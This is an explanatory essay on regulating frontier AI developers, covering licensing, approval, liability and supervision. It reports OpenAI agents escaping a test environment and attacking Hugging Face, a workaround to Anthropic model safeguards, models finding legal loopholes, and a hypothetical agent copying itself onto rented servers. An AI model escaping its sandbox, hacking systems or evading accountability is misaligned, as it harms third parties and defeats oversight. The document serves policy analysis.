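Companies can find gaps in a fixed rule and legally work around it. In 2022, for example, the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly. Officials tightened the rule in 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new version. In 2025 the government required a licence for that chip too.

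AI could make this kind of search much easier. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Wei Liu and colleagues put language models in simulated scenarios based on past regulations and trained them to achieve a goal. Without being told to look for loopholes, the models rediscovered about 61 percent of the known ones and found some new ones. When the researchers patched the rules, the models adapted to the new wording. Some of the known loopholes may have appeared in the models' training data, so the new ones are stronger evidence. The simulation also lacked a real judge, who might reject a far-fetched reading. Still, the experiment used a small model, well behind the frontier.

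Frontier developers would have an unusual advantage in finding loopholes, because they can use their best models before anyone else can. A model might find a loophole in an afternoon that takes a legislature a year to close. Governments can use AI too, for instance to search a draft law for loopholes before it passes, but this works less well if the companies have better models.

Careful drafting can help. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends using as few stand-in measures as possible, reviewing rules often and updating them quickly, and writing a clear purpose into the law. Lawmakers can also write broader definitions. The Biological Weapons Convention bans any kind or amount of biological agent that has no peaceful justification, such as preventing disease, instead of listing banned germs, so it also covers pathogens that nobody has made yet. Many countries' tax laws let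 courts ignore an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax. An AI law could similarly count a start-up's research towards a developer's cap if the developer had arranged for the start-up to do that research to get around the cap.

Each of these remedies gives up some of the certainty that made a fixed rule attractive. Under a broad definition, a company cannot always know in advance whether its plan is legal, and a judge or official must again decide case by case. This uncertainty is especially hard to justify when the penalty is prison. Licensing instead deals with loopholes by forbidding a whole field of activity until an authority gives permission, so a company that invents a method nobody foresaw must ask before using it.

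## Licensing and approval before release

Drug regulation is the best-known example of licensing. A company has to give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new medicine is safe and effective, and cannot sell it while the agency is still deciding. A government could require a frontier AI developer to get permission at several points:

- A company licence would cover the developer itself. Officials would look at its security, management and finances, much as they do before a new bank opens, but they would learn little about any particular model.
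- A training licence would cover a single training run. It could stop a dangerous model before it exists, but officials would have to rely on forecasts of what the model will be able to do.
- A release licence would cover a finished model. Officials would have test results to go on, but by then staff might have used the model internally for months, or a thief might have copied it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would involve officials at all of these points.

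People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually mean what *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls approval regulation, which is more specific than a licence. The regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. A government can demand tests without having a veto, or the reverse, but Carpenter and Ezell argue that the two powers reinforce each other, because a company will follow the testing rules closely if it cannot sell anything otherwise.

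### An approval scheme, stage by stage

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a possible approval scheme for frontier AI, modeled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. The scheme would apply to any model a developer plans to train with more computation than some large threshold.

1. Before training, the developer applies for a Training Authorization. It describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how the model's abilities will grow. The regulator verifies that the agreed safety and security measures are in place.
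2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides write a Certification Basis. This is a list of requirements that the model must meet before the developer can legally deploy it. For each requirement, the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets it.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments. The regulator verifies them and checks the results against the list.
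4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets the legal conditions for using the model, and instructions for continued safety.
5. After deployment, the developer has to keep up the safety and security measures in those instructions.

One requirement might be that the model does not significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer could test this by comparing how well novices plan a harmless but similar laboratory task with and without the model. Agreeing on the experiment in advance makes it harder for the developer to report only the tests that went well and for the regulator to keep adding new ones. If a half-trained model is already much more capable than the developer forecast in the first stage, both sides learn that they understand it less well than they thought.

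As evidence that this kind of process works, *Certified Safe* cites the record of American commercial aviation, which by 2024 had seen only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. But pilot training and air traffic control also contributed to that record. The figure also excludes the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019 in crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the same agency had certified.

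### The case for approval

In 1937 an American company began selling a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze, and over 100 people died. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

That law moved the burden of proof from officials to companies. Missing evidence helps a company that may sell a product until officials prove it is dangerous, but counts against one that needs approval first. This matters especially in frontier AI because developers have most of the information. A developer that needs permission has a reason to hand over its test results, and officials don't have to guess which documents to ask for.

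Approval can also stop harm before it happens. Fines and lawsuits come afterwards, and no company could pay for the worst outcomes that people fear from AI. A regulator also cannot recall a model once its parameters are on thousands of private computers.

Carpenter and Ezell add that requiring approval changes how companies behave well before the regulator decides. Companies test more, because the regulator usually wants more evidence than they would otherwise gather. They also want to stay on good terms with an agency whose approval they will need again. Drug companies make more from their newest products than from their old ones, so even a very profitable firm depends on future approvals. Frontier developers are in a similar position, because a rival can overtake their best model within months.

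### Why AI is harder to approve than a drug

Carpenter and Ezell examine what approval depends on in medicine and find several ways in which frontier AI fits that model badly. They take no position on whether approval is the best way to regulate medicine.

An AI product is hard to define for approval. The FDA approves a particular molecule, which stays the same after approval. An AI product consists of a model, its filters, its instructions and the tools it can use, and the developer may change any of these every week. A model that was safe as a chatbot may be dangerous once it can run programs on a user's computer. If every change needs new approval, the developer can't fix problems quickly, but if no change does, the product on sale may soon differ greatly from the one that was approved.

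Tests of AI models are also weaker than drug trials. Drug regulators know most of the harms a drug can cause, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they will occur. Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug and none develops liver failure. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the true rate is probably lower. This assumes that future patients will be like those in the trial. But people who attack an AI model are unlike ordinary users because they keep trying until something works. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. For some of the gravest risks, nobody can estimate the chance of harm. Carpenter and Ezell call this "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished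 it from risks with known odds.

Harm from AI can also spread far beyond the user. The patient who takes a drug normally bears most of the danger, and doctors can weigh it against the benefit to that patient. But one person who uses a model to build a weapon could endanger millions who never used the model, so officials would learn very little from averaging its effects over all users.

Many parties shape what an AI system does, including the developer, the cloud company that hosts it and the businesses that build products on it, so an approval given to the developer may not cover what the others do. Unapproved drugs are fairly hard to sell openly, partly because insurers pay only for treatments on their lists, but a developer can use an unapproved model internally without any outsider noticing. *Certified Safe* lists such unauthorised use among the five main challenges for its scheme, along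 with poor tests and a compute threshold that might cover too many safe models.

Supporters of approval have replies to much of this. The deployment card could list the tools and uses the approval covers, so that only a major change would need a new application. The regulator can also identify the companies and keep track of them, which is one of the conditions Carpenter and Ezell consider important. There are fewer frontier developers than drug companies, and training a leading model takes many chips, which officials may be able to track.

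Tests can improve as well. When the FDA began to review new drugs before sale, under the 1938 law, it had only 60 days to block an unsafe one, and Congress did not require trials of whether drugs worked until 1962. The agency's standards developed along with the science. Carpenter and Ezell similarly suggest that governments could learn from lighter forms of AI regulation and from better tests before adopting approval. But drug regulators had decades to learn, while AI developers release new models every few months. An approval scheme that starts with poor tests could delay harmless models and officially certify dangerous ones as safe.

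Poor tests would be a problem for supervisors too. But an approval agency has to decide in advance what would count as proof, whereas a supervisor can act on several pieces of incomplete evidence together, such as a failed test, a worried engineer and an unexplained change of schedule.

### The release restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026, the United States government held back releases by the country's two best-known AI developers, although no law required AI models to be approved. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive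 Order*.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public. It also released Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, but only to selected partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

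The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and also found no risk beyond those that other public models already posed.

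Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports and takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. Nvidia had received such letters in 2025 about sales to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal provisions behind the Anthropic letter. The first lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before used the second provision to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

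The letter's legality depends largely on whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, and the model stays on the company's servers. Commerce had said in three earlier opinions that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access.

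Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers an argument in the government's favour, that a foreign company could ask a model huge numbers of questions and use the answers to train its own. However, export rules do not treat releasing a finished program to a foreigner inside the country as an export, even though an expert could laboriously work out much of its source code. The essay concludes that the order's legal basis was "novel and uncertain", while Rozenshtein thought it at least plausible. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

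OpenAI received no such order. It had shown officials its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before launch, and limited the first release to a small group at their request. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, puts the number of approved customers at roughly 20. On the same day, 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline.

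Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often, especially in routine programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. On 8 July, OpenAI got clearance to launch GPT-5.6 broadly.

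Both companies complained about how the government had acted. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. The company argued that withdrawing every model with a flaw this narrow would stop nearly all new releases. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that government control of access should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

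### Licensing without a licensing law

In Anthropic's case the answer depends partly on how licensing is defined, since Commerce did require a licence. But it was an export licence, required of one company after release, and Anthropic could legally have kept serving Americans if it had been able to identify them. OpenAI faced no legal requirement, but it had just seen what happened to its main rival, so refusing the government's request would have been risky.

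The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, although no single step did. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, notes that officials finished the voluntary framework in August but reportedly chose not to publish it. In June, Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that there was no law, no process and no oversight.

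"De facto licensing" fairly describes the effect on the companies, which could not release their models as planned until officials agreed. But it was not the kind of approval regulation that Carpenter and Ezell describe. The government used a veto, but no public rule specified which tests a developer had to run or what result would be good enough. An applicant under *Certified Safe* would know the requirements before the experiments began, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate to find out what would satisfy the government while its products were offline.

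The companies' complaints are therefore a weaker argument against licensing than they may seem. Anthropic had already said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that within weeks the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input, after technology leaders complained that the administration's approach was improvised.

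The episode also shows that a licensing law would have to deal with weaknesses found after approval. Anthropic, outside testers and the US government had together spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before launch, but the government knew of a new way around them within three days of the release. If Fable had needed approval, it might well have received it, and officials would still have had to decide what to do about the Amazon report. They would also have needed a quick way to approve the new filter, because making Anthropic wait months to change an approved product would have delayed the repair.

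### What supervision changes

Supervision is only partly an alternative to licensing. In Wills's proposal, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a frontier model above a compute threshold, unless the developer accepts supervision. Supervisors could then delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence. But a developer that accepts supervision could train models without first proving that each one is safe.

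| | Approval before release | Supervision as Wills proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| When do officials decide? | At fixed points, before a training run or a release | Whenever they see a reason to act |
| Who must act first? | The developer, by applying and providing evidence | The supervisor, by noticing a problem and stepping in |
| What happens after permission? | The developer keeps to the terms of the approval, and officials follow up on reports of harm | Officials go on collecting information and can change what they ask for |

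Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and hopes to release it in April. Under approval, it submits its test results and can't release the model until the agency approves it, even if the review runs past April. Under supervision, officials have followed the model since training began and have known about the April date for months. If they don't object, the developer can release the model without formal approval. If they find that a safeguard often fails, they can tell the company to wait. They can also step in after release, for instance when the company connects the model to new tools in June.

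The difference matters most when an agency has too few staff. Suppose again that 10 of 100 planned releases would be dangerous, but officials have time to study only 40. They judge those 40 correctly but have to pick them at random, so on average they find 4 of the dangerous releases. The other 60 consist of 54 harmless releases and 6 dangerous ones, all of which have to wait under approval but go ahead under supervision. Approval is clearly the better choice if any one of those 6 could cause a catastrophe. If the likely harm is limited and reversible, holding back 54 useful products is hard to justify.

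Wills's argument depends on supervisors doing better than picking releases at random. If they used what they learned during the year to pick out 9 of the 10 dangerous releases, only one would get through, and no harmless release would have to wait for lack of staff. An approval agency could use the same knowledge to clear low-risk models quickly. The two systems would then produce similar results, though the agency would still have to decide on every model.

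Licensing and supervision often overlap in practice. After the FDA approves a drug, it keeps inspecting factories and can demand further trials or take the drug off the market. American nuclear plants need a licence and also have resident inspectors. A law on frontier AI could require approval for the few irreversible steps, such as publishing a powerful model's parameters, and leave the rest to supervisors.

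Supervision can also turn into licensing without a change in the law. If supervisors can delay any release, and developers learn that it is unwise to launch without the supervisors' informal approval, that approval becomes a licence. OpenAI's limited release of Sol shows that this takes little formal power. A legislature that wants to keep supervision separate from licensing could require supervisors to give written reasons for a delay and set a date when it ends unless they renew it.

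The power to revoke a licence is less useful than it looks because a government that relies on a leading AI developer for its own cyber defence would hesitate to shut it down. The early Comptroller of the Currency similarly rarely revoked a bank's charter. A supervisor would have to get most of its influence from smaller measures that the company believes officials will use, such as a short delay or a required repair.

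## Outcome-based rules and liability

An outcome-based rule states the result a company must achieve or avoid and leaves the means to the company. A city that wants quieter nights could order every bar to fit double glazing, or it could set a maximum noise level at the street and let each bar decide how to meet it. The noise limit is outcome-based. For frontier AI, such rules can take three forms:

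- A performance limit sets a measurable result. A law might require a model to refuse 99.9 percent of a standard set of requests for help with biological weapons.
- A principle describes the result in general words, such as "reduce risk to an acceptable level".
- Liability makes a company pay for harm after the event. Officials don't have to approve anything beforehand, because the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to be careful.

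Outcome-based rules and liability let companies choose the cheapest method that works. One developer might filter a model's answers, while another leaves dangerous biology out of the training data. If a law required everyone to use filters, the second developer would have to pay for a filter it might not need. Lawmakers would also have to amend that law whenever somebody invented a better safeguard, whereas under an outcome-based rule a developer could adopt the new method immediately.

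A performance limit works only if someone can measure the outcome, and a principle needs someone to interpret it. Liability works only if someone can prove what caused the harm and the defendant can pay for it. Each of these conditions is hard to meet with frontier AI.

### Performance limits

The most important outcomes are the hardest to measure. Suppose a law allowed each developer at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. To be 95 percent confident from the safety record alone that developers were meeting the limit, a regulator would need about 30,000 combined years of operation without a catastrophe, since 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 5 percent. Six developers would take about 5,000 years to reach that total.

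Lawmakers would therefore have to limit something they can measure sooner, such as a test score, which is another stand-in for danger. A developer could train a model to pass the test without making it much safer. A strict limit can also have side effects. If a regulator had required Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 to stop more attacks, the company might have had to block even more harmless requests.

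Performance limits are more promising for narrow results that officials can check repeatedly. For example, a law could require a developer to be able to stop all its running agents within ten minutes, and an inspector could time this in a drill.

### Principles need an interpreter

Principles can work well once people know what they mean. British employers must protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase that got much of its meaning from a mining case in 1949. Courts take it to require a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Inspectors and judges have applied that test to all kinds of workplaces for decades. "Acceptable risk" in frontier AI has no such history, so one developer could take it to mean a 1 in 100 chance of disaster and another a 1 in a million chance.

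*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) considers how specific the requirements for frontier developers should be. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they can encourage companies to follow the letter of a rule while neglecting its purpose. Principles adapt better, and they suit a regulator that doesn't yet know exactly what companies should do. Specificity is a matter of degree, and the right level can differ from one requirement to the next.

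Schuett and colleagues recommend mostly principles in the early years, with rules where the right practice is already clear. Regulators and third parties would closely watch how developers comply, and governments would urgently hire and train people to do this. The requirements would probably become more specific over time.

The recommendation depends on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
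- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are in the best position to improve these practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be better if some of these are wrong.

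The assumption that regulators are better at judging conduct than at writing rules is plausible. An official who could not design a secure test environment could still ask why the agents inside it were able to reach the internet. But the official would have to know that the environment exists, and another of the assumptions is that regulators lack information. The plan therefore requires close oversight. Without it, the company would decide for itself what the principle means, even though its incentives differ from the public's.

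Oversight can also turn principles into rules. Suppose the law at first only requires developers to keep experimental agents under control. Supervisors examine how each developer does this and find that companies that rehearse an emergency shutdown every month stop their agents far sooner than the others. The agency could then require monthly rehearsals. It would keep the broad duty for problems the new rule doesn't cover, so a company couldn't defend a reckless test by pointing to its rehearsals.

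### When a company cannot pay

Liability avoids much of this interpretation before the event, but it gives a company the right incentive only if it expects to pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets runs a project that has a 1 percent chance of causing $200 billion of damage. A $500 million safeguard would halve that chance, which would reduce the expected damage by $1 billion. But the developer can't pay more than its assets, so the safeguard would reduce its expected liability by only about $100 million, and liability alone would not give it enough reason to buy the safeguard.

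The safeguard is worth 0.5 percent of $200 billion to society, or $1 billion, twice its cost. But the developer can lose at most its $20 billion, so to its owners the safeguard is worth only $100 million. If they care only about money, they will not buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a defendant cannot pay a court judgment with money it doesn't have.

The limit also makes the developer indifferent to how bad the worst accidents are. A different safeguard might leave the chance of an accident at 1 percent but halve the damage, from $200 billion to $100 billion. This would save society $1 billion on average, but the developer would gain nothing because either accident would bankrupt it.

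Compulsory insurance can restore some of the lost incentive. If the developer had to insure against the full $200 billion, a fair premium would be $2 billion without the first safeguard and $1 billion with it, so buying the safeguard would save money. The table shows what halving the risk is worth to the developer under other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Value to the developer | Does it buy the $500 million safeguard? |
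|---|---|---|
| No insurance, and victims always win in court | $100 million | No |
| No insurance, and victims win half the time | $50 million | No |
| $50 billion of insurance, at a price that reflects the safeguard | $350 million | No |
| $200 billion of insurance, at a price that reflects the safeguard | $1 billion | Yes |

In the third arrangement, the developer saves $250 million on its premium and $100 million in expected losses of its own assets. That is still too little. Insurers may also be unwilling to offer even $50 billion of cover for an accident that has never happened, because they set prices from past claims and frontier AI has few. A single fault could also lead to claims from thousands of companies at once, unlike house fires, which are mostly independent of each other.

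The premium must also depend on how careful the developer is. If the insurer can't tell whether the developer has installed a safeguard, the premium is the same either way, and full insurance removes the developer's financial reason to install it. To find out, the insurer would have to inspect the company, which would require much of the access that a supervisor has. The insurer would also be concerned only with the losses it had agreed to cover.

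Insurance makes it more likely that victims of a large but survivable accident get paid. It does not help victims who cannot prove who harmed them, unless the law lets them collect without that proof, and no payment could compensate for human extinction.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most accidents will be much smaller than this. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment that was meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). Sanders and Casar cite the incident to support their ban.

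The conditions for liability are favourable in this case. The harm seems to have been limited. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) described the reported loss of data as fairly benign, since the agents had taken answers to a hacking test. OpenAI is large enough to pay for damage on this scale, and it publicly admitted that its agents were responsible.

Even so, Hugging Face, the most obvious plaintiff, did not want to sue. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack a crime but said that a start-up of about 200 people lacked the legal resources or the will to go to court. Delangue instead asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defences, and the company also wanted full records of what the agents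 had done. On 27 July, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither request.

Lack of money may not be the whole explanation, because Nvidia later agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, according to Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B*. Delangue also called OpenAI a good partner and wanted more cooperation in the industry. A victim that works with a frontier developer may have good reasons to settle quietly, but then the developer pays less than the cost of the harm it caused, and outsiders learn little about what went wrong.

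On 29 September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, asking a California court to bar the company from knowingly causing unauthorised access to computers. The group accuses OpenAI of disabling its agents' cyber safeguards and giving them tasks they could not solve as intended (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

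California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which means conduct that endangers or interferes with the public. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the hack.

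### What a court would have to decide

A 2025 California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own, which limits the defence that nobody told the agents to attack. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta focuses on OpenAI's choices. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, similarly warn that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour instead of management's decisions may end up making the company's defence for it.

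Most American lawsuits over accidents depend on whether the defendant was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. To apply that standard to an AI developer, a judge or jury would have to decide how a careful developer would test a model that can hack, and the science is unsettled. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate standard if reasonable care cannot remove the risk.

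Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, would apply strict liability to advanced AI, as courts do to blasting with dynamite. Under this standard, a company is generally liable for the damage it causes however careful it was. Courts would not have to decide what good AI safety practice is, and companies would have a reason to look for better safeguards even after meeting the usual standard of care. But courts have traditionally applied strict liability to activities that threaten injury or physical damage, and Porcaro admits that extending it to stolen data is far from certain. Strict liability also would not change the limit on what a company can pay.

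Criminal law fits the incident less well. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that existing law is hard to apply to hacking that no human intended. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to a Taiwanese news report, a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Prosecutors would no longer need to prove that someone intended the attack, but they would still have to show what precautions were reasonable. A separate bill by Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability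 proposal*).

All of this assumes someone can identify the company behind an agent. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. If an agent copied itself to a rented server and paid its own bills, there might be no one to sue. Lopez knows of no documented case but argues that current technology would allow one.

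### What the lawsuit can achieve

California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If the court treated each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions in the complaint as a violation by both entities, the penalties would total $88 million. If it counted only the 80 or so occasions on which OpenAI reportedly told the state it had lost control of agents during testing, they would total $400,000. Even the larger sum is small for a company that spends billions a year. Having to give up profits could cost OpenAI more, but the state would have to show which profits came from the risky practices, and a test of an unreleased model may not have earned any.

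A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could therefore matter more than the money. The judge would need to learn what the company does now, choose changes that would help, and check whether the company made them. Courts sometimes appoint an outside monitor for this. The arrangement would be a lot like supervision, but it would cover only one company, start only after an attack, and be overseen by a judge who may have no technically trained staff.

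California has already had trouble getting information from OpenAI. It opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In the complaint, the Attorney General accuses the company of answering with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with his office. The state was still arguing about access four months after the attack. According to Headwaters Wire, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed on 1 October, more than six weeks before California sued.

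A supervisor would have had the right to see OpenAI's test plans and security records before July. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment. A supervisor might have missed those signs too, since OpenAI's own staff had the same information and, by the company's account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told them. The stronger argument for supervision is that officials could have asked beforehand who was watching the agents and how quickly that person could stop them.

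OpenAI already faced the risk of lawsuits when the attack happened. This doesn't show that liability fails to deter, because nobody can count the reckless tests that companies cancelled on their lawyers' advice.

### Where supervision fits

Supervision can provide much of what outcome-based rules lack. Supervisors can tell a developer what a principle requires before anyone gets hurt, and check that a model meets a performance limit. They can also require a developer to hold reserves or insurance against accidents, as bank supervisors require banks to hold capital. A principle, in turn, gives supervisors a standard to apply, so a developer can challenge a demand unrelated to that principle. Liability gives the developer a reason to look for dangers that supervisors have overlooked.

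Supervision and liability can also interfere with each other. Supervisors keep much of what they learn confidential, but an injured person may need the same documents to prove a case. A developer could tell a court that officials had seen its plans and not objected. Some proposals go further and would protect a developer from certain lawsuits if it obtained a safety certificate.

For some harms, supervision is an expensive alternative to liability. If an AI product loses a customer's files, the customer knows whom to blame and the developer can pay, so a lawsuit or the threat of one may be enough. Wills says governments should supervise only where other forms of regulation cannot work, and in this case they can. The argument for supervision is much stronger for an accident whose damage could exceed everything the developer owns, or whose victims might never learn its cause.

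Supervisors could undo the main advantage of an outcome-based rule, which is that developers are free to find a cheaper or better way to meet it. If supervisors see that one developer's filter works well and keep recommending it to the others, a company that prefers a different safeguard may install the filter anyway to avoid an argument.

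## How a supervisor of AI developers would work

How much freedom developers keep under supervision depends on how the supervisor works from day to day. Wills and Bennett describe much the same sequence. A legal trigger brings a company under supervision, and the company then sends regular reports. Supervisors ask for more information when something worries them, examine a few matters closely, and respond to what they find. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, supplies many of the details they leave out, including a standing oversight team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

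### Which companies to supervise

A trigger is the legal test that brings a company under supervision. Wills would start with the companies that build the most capable systems, as judged by training compute or another technical measure. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a useful threshold has to be a compromise between what lawmakers care about and what is measurable.

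Training compute is becoming hard to measure too. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations on a successful training run, 2 × 10²⁵ on generating artificial text for the model to learn from, and 2 × 10²⁵ on an earlier attempt that failed. If everything counts, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is over the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York. If only the successful run counts, the developer is well under it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses whether to count artificial text and failed runs, as well as harder questions, such as how to count a model that keeps learning after release. It also gives an example of a capable model that a compute threshold can miss. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024 that reasoned before answering, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶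 operations to train.

Ball, a policy researcher, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor, would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for broadly capable AI in the past year, or plans to this year, which leaves start-ups exempt. The list of companies that spend this much changes more slowly than the technology, and a legislator with no technical training can understand it. Nobody has to decide when an altered model becomes a new one, because the duties apply to the company.

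Ball and Ramakrishnan's deeper reason is that many dangers don't come from a single model. A spy might steal a developer's powerful training method, or the developer might hire a saboteur. A developer might also own a skilled agent model that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it, and the two could be dangerous when used together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky.

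A company could try to escape a spending test by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that this would be easy to spot.

Each trigger still misses some companies, as these four invented examples show.

| Invented company | Over 10²⁶ operations? | Over $1 billion a year? |
|---|---|---|
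| A giant that trains enormous models | Yes | Yes |
| A giant that trains only small models, which reason for a long time | No | Yes |
| A start-up that spends $300 million, mostly on one enormous model | Yes | No |
| A start-up that finds a way to train a dangerous model for $30 million | No | No |

Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal would cover only developers that have trained a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would include a start-up with a very large model but not a large company with only small models, unless the regulator lowered the compute threshold in one of its regular reviews.

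A law could instead cover any company that meets either the compute test or the $1 billion test. This seems the better choice for supervision, because a harmless company that is covered only has to provide some reports and attend some meetings, whereas officials would see nothing of a dangerous company that is left out. No version of the law would cover the $30 million start-up. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if dangerous abilities become that cheap, regulating the largest developers will be necessary but may not be enough.

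A trigger based on the dangerous abilities themselves, though seemingly more direct, would give developers a reason not to test for them, since a company that never tested would never come under supervision.

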